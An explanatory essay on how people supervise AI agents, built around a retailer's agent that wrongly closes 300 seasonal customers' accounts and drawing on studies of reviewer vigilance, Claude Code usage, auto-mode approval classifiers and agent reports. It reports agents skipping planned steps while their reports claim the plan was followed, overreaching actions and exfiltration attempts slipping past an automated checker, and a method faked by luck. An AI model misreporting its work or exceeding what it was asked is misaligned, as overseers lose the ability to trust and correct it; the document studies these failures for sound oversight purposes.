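Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing flags them. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the compulsory checks in two, and passed them in the other two despite containing a mistake. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

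Participants fixed the hidden mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent in general terms to "check" its code. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the balance wouldn't be zero, but rerunning the example might not. Participants produced evidence of a mistake in 35 cases but failed to recognize what it meant in five of them.

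The retailer's manager would make the same error if she confirmed that the number of closed accounts matched the list. To notice the seasonal customers, she has to check something that would differ if the definition were wrong. In the experiment, Python skill helped people find mistakes, but experience with agents did not.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. When a task with a hidden mistake came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 mistakes. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. The share of mistakes fixed also varied by task, from 8 to 75 per cent.

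Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline in scrutiny over months of real work. They followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten code changes made by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Reviewers in the same projects did not become more lenient towards code written by people.

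Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because people who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. The agents received updates during the study, which weakens this argument because the updates may have improved the code and left less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, nobody can tell how much of the extra approval was justified.

So people who supervise language-model agents miss plausible mistakes while feeling confident, as we would expect from the older research. Neither study compared them with people working without an agent, so we don't know how much of this the automation causes. Neither study reproduced Mackworth's half-hour decline or the slow takeover that Endsley and Kiris found. In the experiment, detection rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen their results.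 Practice may explain part of the gain, but feedback is easy to give, and the retailer could tell the manager every week which of her approvals turned out to be wrong.

As another remedy, *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes replacing the log of an agent's actions with a live view of the application's verified state, which the person can edit. The manager might see a running count of closures by customer type, where a rising number of December customers would stand out.

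### What Anthropic's usage data show

Experiments last an hour or two, so they show little about how people work with agents they are used to. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn here starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
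|---|---|---|
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes, autumn 2025 | Over 45 minutes, January 2026 |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20%, users with fewer than 50 sessions | Over 40%, users with about 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5%, users with around 10 sessions | About 9%, more experienced users |

The first row describes one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

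Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval before acting. People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

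Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruption as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in. The figures also fit other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. New users start with manual approval because it is the default setting. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who started, since users disappointed by the agent may have given up. Even experienced users let more than 90 per cent of turns run without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

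None of this measures the quality of supervision, which would require knowing which turns called for an interruption. Suppose a user interrupts 9 turns in 100. If 10 turns contained a serious mistake and she stopped 9 of them, she is an excellent supervisor. But the interruption rate would be the same if she stopped all 9 because the agent was slow and caught no mistakes. Counting the agent's questions has the same limitation, and Anthropic accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. Anthropic also used Claude to classify the reasons for stopping. The data come mostly from programming, where people can test the results before releasing them, which the retailer can't do with a closure.

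Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that each prompt set off around ten actions on average. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. An agent can end up making a planning decision during execution. The definition of "inactive", for example, determines which customers the company keeps, but the agent chose it while writing a query.

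### Approval fatigue and automated approval

Asking a person to approve every action may not prevent such slips, because people often stop reading the requests. This is known as approval fatigue. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or pressure rather than growing trust.

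Approval prompts can also leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, a manager who sees "run close_accounts.py" can't tell whether the script will close 50 accounts or all 40,000.

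According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these requests may deserve approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, but so many routine requests give them little reason to read the next one closely.

In 2026 Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which another model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The agent can read files and edit those within the project without approval. For riskier actions, a quick filter blocks anything doubtful. A slower check with written reasoning then reconsiders what the filter blocked. Both see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three refusals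 in a row, or 20 in one session, the program stops the agent and alerts the user.

Anthropic reports these error rates:

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Let the action through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | Let the action through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

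The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. These are a vendor's results for its own product. The 17 per cent is also based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Those cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed.

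In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than having no approvals, but arguably less safe for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Anthropic gives no comparable miss rate for people who click through prompts, so we don't know where a tired reviewer falls between no approvals and careful review.

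In the account closure example, a checker of this kind could stop the agent from deleting records or emailing the customer list to a stranger. But it would probably allow the 300 wrong closures, because the manager asked the agent to close inactive accounts, and the checker doesn't receive the database search results it would need to detect the December orders.

### When the agent should ask

An agent can interrupt less without hiding its doubts if it asks only when an answer is worth the trouble. The idea comes from decision theory, where the *value of information* is the improvement a person can expect from learning something before acting. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. As a rule for an agent, it says to ask when the expected loss that an answer would avoid exceeds the cost of interruption and delay:

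*p × q × L > c + d*

Here *p* is the chance that the planned action is wrong, *q* is the chance that the answer would correct it, *L* is the loss from a wrong action, *c* is the loss from interrupting the person and *d* is the loss from waiting.

Suppose wrongly closing an account costs the retailer £40 in lost orders, and the manager will certainly recognise a seasonal customer from the order history. Interrupting her costs £3 of her time, and the delay costs another £1. If one in every eight accounts belongs to a seasonal customer, asking about an account costs £4 and avoids an expected loss of £5, so the agent should ask. If the company could reopen the account and undo all the damage for £8, the expected loss would be only £1, and the agent should close the account without asking.

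Now suppose the agent asks about its definition instead. If six months is wrong, the mistake would affect 300 accounts at £40 each, a loss of £12,000. Even if the agent sees only a 10 per cent chance of that, the answer is worth £1,200, and the question still costs about £4. Asking separately about all 2,400 accounts would prevent the same wrong closures but cost £9,600. The rule therefore favours asking early about assumptions that many later actions depend on.

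Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this kind of rule on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds that acting can produce information, because the person may correct the result. Learning from corrections works better for reversible actions with quick feedback, such as a search, than for the closures.

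The weak point is *p*, because the agent has to estimate it. An agent that puts the chance of an error in its definition at one in 10,000 values the answer at £1.20 and never asks. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) found a related weakness in a version of the value-of-information rule that measured only how much a question would reduce uncertainty, not what was at stake. With the same fixed budget of interruptions, an agent using this rule asked about as many questions as the agents it was compared with but chose worse ones. Its estimates of a question's value had no correlation with those of a separate judge.

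The manager should therefore not rely on the rule where she already knows a mistake would be serious. For those cases she can use the escalation conditions in the commitment record, which apply however confident the agent is, and use the rule for the rest. A budget could limit optional questions, but it should never restrict compulsory ones.

### Absence, handover and requests that come too late

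The rule works only if somebody is there to answer, but the manager works only eight hours a day. If the agent keeps working after she leaves, it can close 1,600 accounts between 5 p.m. and 9 a.m. If it closes accounts only while she is at work, the job takes three working days. At night, the agent could run searches and check invoices, which don't change any customer's account.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) works out how long an agent should look for an answer itself while the person is away. Another search is worthwhile if it costs less than its chance of success multiplied by the saving from success. That saving is the cost of the person's answer plus the cost of the expected wait. Suppose the manager is free in one period out of four, so the agent waits four periods on average. If each period costs £1 and her answer costs £2, the agent saves £6 by finding the answer itself. A £1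 search is then worthwhile while its chance of success is above one in six. That chance usually falls as searches fail, and eventually the agent should stop searching and wait.

The meaning of an unanswered request should also be clear beforehand. For the closures, no answer should mean no. If the program treats silence as approval after an hour, the closures could go ahead for 50 customers while the manager is at lunch.

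Sometimes an answer isn't enough and the agent has to hand over the work. Mirsky and colleagues describe research on *transfer of control*, which weighs who would make the better decision against the delay and the effort of coordinating. They point out that actions may already be under way when control changes hands, and that escalation fails if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to respond. Imagine that the agent hands over in the middle of a batch, with 30 accounts closed and 20 more waiting in the closing tool's queue. The manager is now formally in charge, but the queue goes on closing accounts while she reads the message. The program should halt the queue first and then tell her:

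- which accounts the agent has closed and which are still waiting;
- why it stopped and what it was unsure about;
- what she can still reverse, and until when;
- what will happen if she does nothing.

A request can also come too late, for instance if the agent emails the customers before asking the manager to approve the wording. Every request should therefore include a deadline, the last moment at which a "no" would still change the outcome.

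Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers, guides and other documents about agents to see which safeguards they made visible. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agent's actions, but only 6 clearly showed where checkpoints were placed and only 2 clearly showed ways to recover from mistakes. Developers may have controls they don't describe, so these counts don't establish how many agents lack them. They do mean that a company choosing an agent will often have to ask the vendor whether approval comes before or after a change.

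Placing the checkpoints well can also save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, noticed that people who find a mistake confirm the result, trace the cause, correct it and have the agent redo everything that followed. They built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time. Among 48 participants, 81 per cent preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5 per cent less time. The model is based only on time, though, and a mistake that is quick to fix can still lose the retailer a customer.

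### The review load for 2,400 closures

The manager's time is also limited. If she spends 20 seconds on each account, long enough to glance at its order history, 2,400 accounts take 13.3 hours. Reviewing them in 48 batches of 50, at two minutes per batch, takes 1.6 hours.

The second figure leaves out the time lost to interruptions. At 100 closures an hour, a batch comes up every half hour. If the manager needs three minutes each time to get back to what she was doing, the 48 interruptions add 2.4 hours and bring the total to four hours.

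Two minutes for 50 accounts is also only 2.4 seconds per account, too little to read an order history. She could instead draw six accounts at random and spend 20 seconds on each. A batch contains about six December customers, so there is a 44 per cent chance that her sample includes none of them. After four batches, the chance that she has still seen none is below 4 per cent. She will probably discover the problem early, although by the fourth batch she may already have approved closing about 19 December customers' accounts.

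Batch review works well for this mistake because the mistake is common and she would recognise it. It works much less well for others:

- **Rare mistakes.** Over the whole run she opens 288 accounts, or 12 per cent. If a single account belongs to a hospital that orders every two years, it has an 88 per cent chance of going through unseen.
- **Patterns across batches.** If two accounts in every batch belong to schools, no batch looks unusual, but the agent closes 96 school accounts.
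- **Mistakes that come late.** If the agent sorts the list with the longest gaps first, the customers who last ordered in December come near the end, after dozens of batches in which the manager found nothing wrong.

The simple remedy for the last problem is to put the list in random order before dividing it into batches. To catch the patterns, a program can total the closures by customer type after each batch. Rare mistakes are harder to catch, because checking a bigger sample soon takes 13 hours again. It is more efficient for the program to pick out unusual accounts, such as those with very large past orders, and send them all to the manager along with the random six.

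### One supervisor and many agents

A manager who spends two minutes on a batch every half hour appears to have time for more agents. Since the early 2000s, robotics researchers have studied how many robots one person can handle. Michael Goodrich, Dan Olsen and their colleagues called the time a robot can work acceptably without attention its *neglect time*, and the time a person needs to get it working acceptably again its *interaction time*. They estimated the number of robots by dividing the neglect time by the interaction time and adding one.

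For the retailer's agent, 30 minutes divided by 2, plus one, gives 16 agents. With three minutes for each change of task, an interaction takes five minutes and the number falls to seven. If the manager spends the full 20 seconds on every account, a batch takes almost 17 minutes and she can supervise only two agents. The number she can supervise depends mostly on how carefully she is expected to review each account, so a company that sets the number of agents first also decides how carefully she can review.

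Even these numbers hold only if the agents need attention one at a time. When several need it at once, some have to wait, and Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed that, with drones, this waiting lowers the number one person can manage. Some of the waiting happens because operators don't notice that a drone needs them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* extends its analysis to several agents that share one person, and what each agent should do depends on the same downsides of asking, searching and waiting.

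When questions queue up, the manager should start with the one whose answer would prevent the most loss per minute of her time, or the one with the closest deadline. If 16 branches of the retailer each run a copy of the agent, the program should also merge questions that depend on the same assumption. One answer about seasonal customers could then correct all 16 copies. If she had to approve each branch separately, she would let the same mistake through whenever she was tired.

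Neglect time is harder to measure for a language-model agent than for a robot. A robot that needs help often stops or drives into a wall, but an agent with the wrong definition of "inactive" keeps working at full speed and reports success, so it appears not to need help. The 45-minute turns in Anthropic's data therefore don't show how long a person can safely look away. To find that out, the retailer has to run the agent on the copy of the database for different lengths of time and count the wrong closures made before each check.

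## Reviewing finished work and answering for it

Once a run is over, the supervisor no longer has to keep up with the agent. She can compare the finished work with what she wanted, repair any damage and change the terms before the next run. She has 30 days to find and reverse any mistaken account closures, because the company cannot reopen an account after that.

### Comparing the work with the records

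The review has four steps:

1. Compare the result with the goal. The manager wanted to remove customers who had left, so she sorts the closed accounts by the customers' past orders.
2. Compare the actions with the commitments. For each entry in the commitment record, she looks for evidence that the agent kept it, such as its requests for approval and her replies.
3. Compare the agent's report with independent records. She checks each claim against something the agent didn't write, such as the database's own log of closures.
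4. Change the terms. She reverses what she can, works out where the failure began, and revises the instructions, limits or commitments for the next run.

It makes sense to leave the agent's report until the third step, because a person who reads it first may look only at the work it mentions, which can be a small part of the whole. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 real sessions in which developers used coding agents. An agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven, and a language model given only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

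Some of these omissions are harmless, since supervisors don't need to read about every file an agent opened. But reports left out about as much in sessions that later needed human correction as in the others, so supervisors can't use gaps in a report to identify the runs that need correcting. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions. An agent that skipped the December check might therefore report having done it.

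No one knows how often such reports contain false claims. When simpler rules couldn't match a claim to the log, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported it. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model accepted 66 and a human reader accepted 36, so they drew no conclusion from the model's verdicts. A company that uses a second model to check reports against logs should first compare its verdicts with a human reader's on a sample of claims.

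More favourably, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their proposed code changes generally matched the changes. But a report can be accurate in everything it mentions and still omit an important step. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should accept only records that the surrounding systems capture at the time, never an agent's account of itself. That is the right rule for establishing what happened, but the agent's report is still worth reading because a claim that contradicts the log shows the manager where to look.

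The layout of the records also matters. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that turns a finished run into a diagram of its steps. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed runs with mistakes, some in the user's prompt and some in the agent's work. The diagram helped them understand the runs and find more mistakes, but they succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. In one study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned interface. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the new design raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy.

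### How developers supervise agents at work

Few people fully review finished work every time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Sixteen of them used agents for their jobs several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

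The developers described four forms of oversight work. The first is choosing the agent's settings and writing standing instructions before giving it a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had never changed the default settings. A third had little choice, because another team had set up the agent.

The developers also drafted plans with the agent, split large tasks into parts that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial piece of code themselves. The hard part was knowing how much to spell out, because an instruction that seemed obvious to a developer might not be obvious to the agent.

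Most of the developers never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning during the run, and those who looked at it only skimmed. The developers noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong didn't recover when given the right context, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about the fourth form, review after the run. They reviewed more thoroughly when more was at stake. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because they understood the code less well than if they had written it themselves. They also had to repeat the full review after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else while fixing the problem.

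This pattern gives some support to Baum and colleagues' claim that supervision of agents is weakest during the run. Dhanorkar and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. That explanation wouldn't apply to a 24-hour run. The interviewers also asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly determined the four forms they found. Interviews can only establish what people say they do, and nobody counted the mistakes that got past these developers.

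### When the developers' shortcuts work

The developers relied on four shortcuts to get through their reviews. At first, one researcher saw these as risky habits and another saw them as ways of coping. They settled on calling the shortcuts imperfect but necessary. Whether a shortcut is sound depends on the task.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of its work. One looked at the plan and the final result and said, "I don't care what it does in between". This is reasonable if a program makes the agent follow the steps, or if every step leaves a result that someone can check. Otherwise it is risky, because agents often skip steps, even in plans they wrote themselves. At the retailer, a manager who reviewed only the plan would see the December check listed and assume the agent had done it.

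Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the tests captured everything the designer wanted. The argument is valid, but its condition is hard to meet. The test "no closed account has an order in the past six months" would pass for all 2,400 closures, because it uses the same wrong definition as the agent's search. Tests are most useful when somebody who knows the customers writes them before seeing the agent's work.

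As a third shortcut, developers glanced at the output, checking whether an important file was missing or skimming a summary to see whether the changes fitted the agent's stated reasons. A glance is enough to catch visible mistakes, such as an empty folder or a report in the wrong language, but it won't reveal that an account number in a list belongs to a seasonal customer. Comparing the agent's actions with its reasons won't reveal a mistake either if both rest on the same false assumption.

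Finally, developers trusted agents more in areas they knew less about. One read every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it. Dhanorkar and colleagues see this as a sign of automation bias. It is the least defensible of the four shortcuts, because the reviewer relies on the agent where she is least able to notice a mistake. It may be acceptable for a prototype that nobody depends on, but someone who knows the subject should check anything else. One developer instead gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed. Comparing results can expose a random error, but two agents that both take "inactive" to mean six months without an order will make the same mistake on all 300 seasonal customers.

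### An acceptable result from an unacceptable method

Three of these shortcuts can lead a reviewer to accept a result without examining how the agent reached it. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026), Passi and Singh describe what such a reviewer can miss. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks. Passi also worked on the interview study, so the two projects are not fully independent.

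In one task, the agent had to use data from videos to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the accepted range, and the scientists at first counted it as a success. When they reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at nearly the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

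The distinction matters because a method that works by luck on one set of data may fail on the next. The retailer could have been lucky too. If the manager had first run the clean-up in January, every regular December customer would have ordered within the past six months, so the agent would have kept their accounts and a review of the result would have found nothing wrong. She might then have used the same definition in October with more confidence.

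Passi and Singh call the space between what a person asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. The agent turns the goal into a plan and then the plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. With the flies, the goal was sound but the execution failed. The retailer's agent went wrong when it turned "inactive" into a six-month search, and again if it skipped the December check.

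They list four components of effective oversight: knowing what the system can and can't do, observing enough of its actions, having meaningful control over its behaviour, and intervening in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell when to press it. In the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. In their example of how hard observation can be, five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents, producing a 7,230-word log.

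A single case from the fieldwork is enough to show that a correct output doesn't prove the method was sound, so the manager needs to see at least some of the agent's intermediate results even when the final list looks right. The fieldwork gives detailed cases from a specialised setting, and it doesn't establish how often agents reach good results by bad methods.

### Blame without power

A review may also have to settle who is responsible. Passi and Singh warn that supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", a term they take from a 2019 paper by Madeleine Clare Elish. Such a person absorbs the blame for failures that other people's decisions made likely, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The retailer's manager could easily be blamed because her name is on every approval, even though the vendor may have decided what the approval screen showed and her employer may have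 allowed her two minutes for 50 accounts.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* proposes placing all responsibility on the people who configure the agent, and recommends strict liability, meaning legal responsibility without proof of fault. The aim is to stop firms from using an agent's apparent decisions to avoid responsibility. But if the manager wrote the instructions and someone else set her workload, a rule based only on configuration could still make her responsible.

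Baum and colleagues also defend responsibility without fault, but in a narrower sense. They hold that the person who sets an agent's terms must *answer for* harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did everything right. This means she owes the people affected an explanation and a justification. It doesn't by itself mean that she deserves blame, and who pays compensation is a separate question.

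The right to demand an answer belongs to those whose interests the terms should have protected, such as a customer whose account has gone. That right doesn't lapse because nobody can reconstruct what the agent was doing. The manager can reply in several ways:

- She can *justify* the closure by showing that it was right, for instance because the customer had asked for it.
- She can *excuse* it by accepting that it was wrong but explaining why it would be unfair to blame her, for instance because she could not reasonably have known about the customer's habits.
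- She can deny that the agent caused the harm, or argue that preventing it was not part of her role.
- If none of these is true, she can acknowledge the failure and apologise.

Blame becomes appropriate only if she can neither justify the closure nor excuse it.

Baum and colleagues hold that a supervisor can be asked to explain a harm that nobody could foresee, even if she did nothing wrong. This may seem unfair. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity, in the situation itself, to respond to the reasons against what they did, and an unforeseeable harm offers no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt their co-author Maximilian Kiener's reply that the supervisor had an earlier opportunity, when she set the terms and could take precautions against that type of harm. She can therefore explain which precautions she took and why, even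 if they failed.

This reply also limits who can fairly be asked to answer. If answerability depends on having had the opportunity to take precautions, a manager who couldn't change the instructions or slow the run never fully had that opportunity. The people who kept those decisions should answer for them. The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear, since objecting to blaming people who lack power is compatible with asking those who have it to explain how they used it. Baum and colleagues accept that employers and regulators may restrict what a supervisor can write into the terms, but they don't say how much restriction would end the supervisor's answerability. They also leave cases with several supervisors, which most companies have, to later work.

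Passi and Singh recommend that organisations give supervisors specific powers, dedicated time and access to records. The last column of the table applies the reasoning about precautions to each of these:

| Condition | What the manager needs | Who should answer if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the terms, halt the run, withdraw the agent's login, order a rerun and reject the result | Whoever kept these powers |
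| Time | Working hours set aside for review, in proportion to the number of accounts | Whoever set her workload |
| Records | The terms in force, the log of actions and a copy of what each approval screen showed her | Whoever built or bought the system without them |

The records have to last until complaints are likely to arrive, which for seasonal customers means at least until the new year. The retailer also needs a contract that gives it access to the vendor's logs after a failure, because the vendor may not share them otherwise.

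The manager and the vendor can share responsibility in this way and still each owe a full answer for the same closure. Baum and colleagues reject the idea that responsibility is a fixed amount to divide. But a manager called to a meeting to "answer for" 300 closures will probably hear an accusation, and her employer may intend one. The company should therefore keep the review separate from any disciplinary process, or people will have good reason to leave things out.

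### Tracing the 300 closures

Take the run in which the agent used an export in place of the live invoice system and skipped the December check, and the manager approved the sample without reading it. Suppose the invoice check removed nobody, so the agent closed all 2,400 accounts. Its report reads, "Closed 2,400 inactive accounts in line with the agreed plan." A few days later she reviews the run:

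| Question | Where she looks | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the result meet the goal? | Order histories of the closed accounts | 300 belong to seasonal customers |
| Did the agent spare open invoices? | Live invoice system, now working again | Yes |
| Did it ask after every 50 closures? | Message log | Yes, and she approved every batch |
| Can the company reverse the closures? | Five reopened accounts and a saved copy | Yes, for 30 days |
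| Is the report accurate? | Database log and results of each step | The number is right, but the December check left no result |

The agent kept every commitment in the record and still closed the accounts of 300 good customers. Working backwards, the manager finds that the six-month search put these customers on the list. The third step of the plan should have taken them off, but the record contained no commitment to spare December customers. She and the agent had also agreed that it would declare any change to the plan, but nobody had entered that in the record either, so the program that checked the commitments could enforce neither. The manager could still have noticed these customers in the sample.

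The failure therefore had more than one cause. The agent didn't follow the plan, the record was incomplete, and the manager's inspection was careless. Correcting only the agent would leave the other two faults in place.

She can't justify the closures, because they went against her own purpose. Whether she has an excuse depends on her working conditions. If she had the order histories on her screen and enough time to read them, her excuse is weak. If her employer expected her to approve 50 accounts in two minutes, the employer has to answer for that. Whoever built the system should explain why it let the agent continue after a step produced no result.

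The first task is to reopen the 300 accounts and check that everything in them has come back. Then she amends the record. Baum and colleagues describe inspection as a way for a supervisor to discover commitments she held without having written them down. The manager had written that the company values seasonal customers. She now sees that she meant something stricter, namely that the agent should never close such an account unless a person has looked at it. The new entries might be:

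| Entry | When it applies | What the agent must do | How the system enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare seasonal customers (new) | The customer ordered in any of the last three Decembers | Leave the account open unless the manager approves that closure individually | A program checks the order dates before each closure |
| Declare changes (new) | The agent wants to skip or replace a step | Say so and wait for an answer | No step starts until the one before it has left a result or the manager has approved a change |
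| Keep closures reversible (changed) | The agent closes an account | Ensure that the company can reopen it for 90 days, not 30 | The database keeps closed accounts for 90 days |

The agent is the debtor in all three entries and the manager is the creditor. The longer period extends past the Christmas trade. The manager also changes her own part of the arrangement: she promises to read the full order histories of a few accounts from each batch, which the approval screen will show.

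An amendment can be too specific to the failure that prompted it. A rule about December would not protect people who buy garden furniture every April. The manager could extend the first entry to anyone who ordered in the same month of two different years, which would also protect some customers nobody has thought of yet. But each exception gives her more accounts to decide on. The scientists in the biology laboratory faced a similar choice when they wrote prompts. A short prompt left the agent to choose the method, while a detailed one could specify so much of the method that the agent had little left to work out.

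Other people should have a say before the new terms take effect. The sales department may disagree about a customer whose only order was last December, and the customers who complained can explain what they expected. The manager should keep the old version of each entry with the date and the reason for the change, so next year's supervisor doesn't delete the December rule because it seems to slow the agent down.

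She can carry the changes into the next run by editing a saved version of the process or revising the original prompt. In an experiment, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods in success, time or difficulty. People tended to prefer editing the saved process when the changes were small.

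## Testing whether the supervision works

The manager has better terms for the next run and has promised to read some order histories from each batch, but neither change proves that she will catch the next mistake. During the first run, the retailer already had an approval button, a database log and a manager whose name was on every batch, and the agent still closed the accounts of 300 good customers.

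A button for objecting, a log to read and a named supervisor for customers to complain to don't show that a wrong closure would be stopped. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* warns against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control". Manheim and Homewood likewise hold that a company can't demonstrate meaningful supervision by stating that there is a human in the loop. It has to argue that its method is sufficient for a particular risk. To do that, it needs to compare the harm that occurs with the supervisor in place with the harm that would occur without her.

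Signs of activity are a poor measure of whether supervision works. When Dissanayake and colleagues recorded people checking an agent's code, neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished those who fixed a hidden mistake from those who missed it. Successful checks took nearly twice as long on average (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and people spent more of that time not typing. A log that counts clicks could therefore miss the most useful part of the work.

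### Four conditions and a test for each

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. In their view, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first three make her morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effectiveness amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. These conditions, which the paper derives conceptually, overlap with the four components that Passi and Singh drew from fieldwork. Each condition can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

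*Causal power* means that the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast real options with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. An option the supervisor has for only a split second doesn't give her causal power either. The retailer can test the stop button on the copy of the database by pressing it in the middle of a batch and counting the closures that follow. It should also have the manager reject a batch and check whether those accounts are still open the next day.

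*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The exercise with ten customers tests part of this by having the manager predict what the agent will do. She should also judge some accounts before seeing the agent's choice, since Sterz and colleagues warn that a system's output can draw people's attention to whatever supports it. If she judges an account correctly on her own but then approves the agent's wrong answer, she has the knowledge but the screen is misleading her.

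A supervisor with *self-control* can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires her to keep her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. To test whether the manager stays attentive, the retailer can place mistakes that are equally hard to spot in the first and seventh hours of her day and compare how many she catches in each.

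*Fitting intentions* are hard to observe directly, but a company can observe how a supervisor behaves when good supervision conflicts with her own interests. Suppose the manager earns a bonus for closing 2,000 accounts. The retailer can compare how she responds to similar mistakes before and after she reaches the target. Paperwork can also discourage good supervision. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may leave some wrong outputs uncorrected.

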